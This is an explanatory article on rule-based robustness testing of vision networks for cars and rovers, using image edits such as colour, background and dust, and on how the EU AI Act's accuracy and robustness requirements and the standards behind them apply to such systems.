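Step 4 finds what the failures have in common, which may not be what caused them. In one analysis, a change to blue appeared in 69 percent of the image pairs. If the editor also made 69 percent of the other vehicles blue, the colour would not explain the failures. The next round provides better evidence because it makes vehicles blue on purpose and measures how often the network fails.

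Mozumder and colleagues tested networks for driving, for a campus rover at NASA's Ames research centre and for Mars images. The driving data come from the CARLA simulator, although the paper's introduction describes them as real-world. The researchers used generative models to produce enough starting images that met each driving rule's precondition. The Mars images are real photographs from NASA rovers, and the network has to mark big rocks in them. The table gives the share of edited images on which the network broke the rule.

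| Precondition | Required behaviour | Edit | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle within 10 metres, ahead, same lane | Not accelerate | Vehicle made green | 39.7% |
| | | Vehicle made blue | 11.3% |
| | | Vehicle made a truck | 10.5% |
| | | Vehicle made a green truck | 25.5% |
| | | Whole background | 0% |
| Green light, no vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the lane | Accelerate | Whole background | 63.7% |
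| | | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Leftmost lane, not in an intersection | Not steer left | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | | Lighting and pole | 51.3% |
| Big rocks in the terrain | Mark them | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

The result for green vehicles is the clearest fault, because a vehicle's colour doesn't affect whether it is safe to accelerate towards it. Perhaps the network learned to accelerate in response to green because its training scenes included traffic lights. Adding green objects elsewhere in the picture would test this.

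Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify a network's weaknesses, but the figures give little support for this. If lighting and the traffic light pole caused failures independently, changing both would produce failures in 48 percent of tests (1 − 0.709 × 0.733), close to the measured 51.3 percent. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

The zero for background changes under the 10-metre rule may also be less reassuring than it looks. New backgrounds often stopped the network from accelerating at a green light. If they generally make it less likely to accelerate, it will tend to satisfy "must not accelerate" whether or not it has detected the vehicle in front. Testing a pair of rules that require opposite actions can reveal this, but testing either rule alone would not.

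### Checking that the edited images still qualify

SeFaR's test step checks only the postcondition, on the assumption that the edit left the precondition intact. Image editors sometimes change more than the prompt specifies, so Mozumder and colleagues also checked the edited images against the precondition. For the driving and campus images, they trained classifiers to recognise each part of a precondition, with average accuracies of 94.5 and 96.7 percent. For the Mars images, they asked a multimodal model whether the picture contained big rocks.

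By these checks, 93.4 percent of edited images still met the precondition. The share that failed the check was 8.7 percent for driving, 4.5 percent for the campus rover and 0.3 percent for Mars. The worst case was the green-light rule with edits that changed tree density, where 28.6 percent failed.

Mozumder and colleagues examined images from this case and concluded that the classifiers had wrongly rejected many valid ones. This is plausible, since a classifier that is 94.5 percent accurate makes enough mistakes to account for much of the 8.7 percent. If one such classifier wrongly accepted invalid images and wrongly rejected valid ones at the same rate, about 3.6 percent of the driving images would actually be invalid. However, they also report that the green light was not always clearly visible in the starting image. A camera-only network can't reasonably be expected to respond to a light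 that the picture barely shows.

The check covers all edited images, but it matters most for those on which the network failed, because an invalid image there is wrongly counted as a failure of the network. On average, 16.3 percent of tests produced a failure and 6.6 percent of images did not pass the precondition check. If the two averages cover the same images and every invalid image was also a failure, two fifths of the reported failures would be false. For the green-light rule with a new background, the same worst case still leaves a failure rate of about 48 percent, so invalid images can't account for that result. Running the check on the failing images alone would show how many failures are false in the other results.

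### What belongs in the precondition

Mozumder and colleagues chose irrelevant features that they considered uncontroversial, such as the weather for the rule about Mars rocks. A rock is indeed there whatever the weather, but dust can hide it from the camera. Suppose the network misses a rock in thin dust, where anyone could see it, and another in dust so thick that the picture shows nothing. Whether these count as failures depends on how the engineer words the precondition:

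| Precondition | Miss in thin dust | Miss in thick dust |
|---|---|---|
| There is a big rock in front of the camera | Failure | Failure |
| There is a big rock and no dust storm | Excused | Excused |
| There is a big rock that people can see in the image | Failure | Excused |

No network can satisfy the first wording, because none can reliably find a rock that left no trace in the image. A network could satisfy the second and still stop working in the lightest haze. The third makes the most sensible distinction, but using it requires a way to measure whether people can see the rock.

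The driving rules have similar problems even in clear weather. The green-light rule requires the car to accelerate if no vehicle is close ahead, even if a pedestrian is on the crossing. The rule for the leftmost lane forbids steering left, so a car that obeyed it on a left-hand bend would leave its lane. Both conditions are too broad, and a network that breaks these rules may be driving correctly. The 10-metre condition is too narrow, because the rule allows a car to accelerate towards a stationary truck 15 metres away, a distance it covers in about 1.1 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour.

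Showing people the edited images would measure visibility directly but, as with the cars, would require new answers for each kind of scene and dust. An easier method is to compare each edited image with its original. If someone has marked the rock's outline in the original, a program can measure the contrast between rock and soil before and after the edit. This method would still need human answers to determine how much contrast is enough. Contrast is also a poor guide to the weather that a rover would meet, because the words "dust storm" don't specify how dense the editor should make the dust.

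Another vision model can do the check at almost no cost, as in the Mars experiment, but it may share the weaknesses of the network under test. If both models fail on images with thin dust, the check removes the images that should count as failures.

Whoever writes the condition decides which failures count. In SeFaR, this is the domain expert. Rover developers helped write the rules for the rovers, and the driving rules come from part of Virginia's traffic code. Developers know best what their cameras can do, but they gain from a narrow condition because it makes their product look more reliable. They should fix the condition before they see the test results and publish how many cases it excludes. Finding 99 percent of rocks under a condition that covers half of all driving time is a weaker result than finding 99 percent under one that covers nearly all of it.

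### Outside the condition

An if-then rule permits anything when its precondition is false. A rover that drives at full speed into thick dust doesn't violate a rule that covers only visible rocks, although a hidden rock can still damage it. The engineer therefore needs a second rule for when the precondition is false.

For a car in fog, the second rule could limit speed so that the car can stop within the distance it can see. If v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and d the visible distance, the requirement is

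$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can safely travel at up to about 64 kilometres an hour if it can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead, and 36 if it can detect them 20 metres ahead. These limits apply only to obstacles that don't move towards the car.

The suitable response depends on the machine. A rover can stop, wait for the dust to settle and let people on Earth decide. A car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. Handing over to a driver takes time, and at 100 kilometres an hour a car travels 139 metres in five seconds. A network that only labels photographs can pass an image to a person without labelling it, as long as someone is available to look at it.

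Each of these responses depends on the system detecting that the precondition no longer holds. In operation there is no undamaged original to compare with, so the system has to rely on something it can measure on the spot. That measurement should come from a separate sensor, such as radar or a visibility sensor, rather than the same camera and network. If the network misses a vehicle 8 metres ahead, a check based on its output will also wrongly indicate that the 10-metre rule doesn't apply.

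The check needs its own test, with separate rates for needless withdrawals and missed ones. Suppose fog hides vehicles from a detector for 10 hours in every 1,000. If a monitor misses one of those hours and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the clear ones, it hands over to a person for about 29 hours, roughly 20 of them unnecessarily. People who receive mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously. A test of driving rules can also fail to reveal too much caution, because a car that never moves obeys every rule against accelerating or steering left and fails only the rule that requires it to go.

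### Faults, attacks and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, separates accidental disturbances from deliberate ones. *Article 15* of the Act requires AI systems classified as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised people to exploit a system's weaknesses. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples.

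Which paragraph applies depends on who caused the change, not on its appearance or strength. If mud on a road sign happens to make a detector misread it, paragraph 4 is the natural place to look, but if someone paints the same pattern to fool the detector, paragraph 5 applies. Neither paragraph sets a perturbation budget or a severity level. Some failures fit neither description well, since a green truck is not a fault or an attack. They probably fall under the general duty in paragraph 1 to perform consistently at an appropriate level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis that draws on machine-learning research, also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

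Article 13 of the Act comes closest to a precondition. As adopted in 2024, it requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. The maker of a roadside detector might have to write that the detector misses more vehicles when visibility falls below 200 metres. The road operator would then know when to be careful, but the disclosure doesn't set the visibility at which the detector must work. A provider that listed all cloudy weather as a risk would have disclosed the weakness, but would still have to show that the system's robustness was appropriate under Article 15.

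Neither article applies directly to the driving network in a car. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists motor vehicles among the products that have their own safety legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps most of the Act's requirements from applying directly to these products and adds machinery to the list. However, Annex III lists safety components in the management of road traffic as high-risk, so a roadside camera that warns of stopped vehicles would probably have to meet both articles.

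The amendment also postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the products that Annex I covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities, such as a camera for a state road agency, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

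Technical standards are supposed to define what an appropriate level means in practice. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requested separate standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

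The most relevant standards are at an early stage. DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of both the robustness and accuracy parts of its *AI trustworthiness framework*, less than 16 months before the first requirements apply. CEN's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. A standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision was still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

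If these standards set test conditions, their drafters will decide much of what a detector must withstand and what its maker may exclude. The public has limited insight into that work. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).
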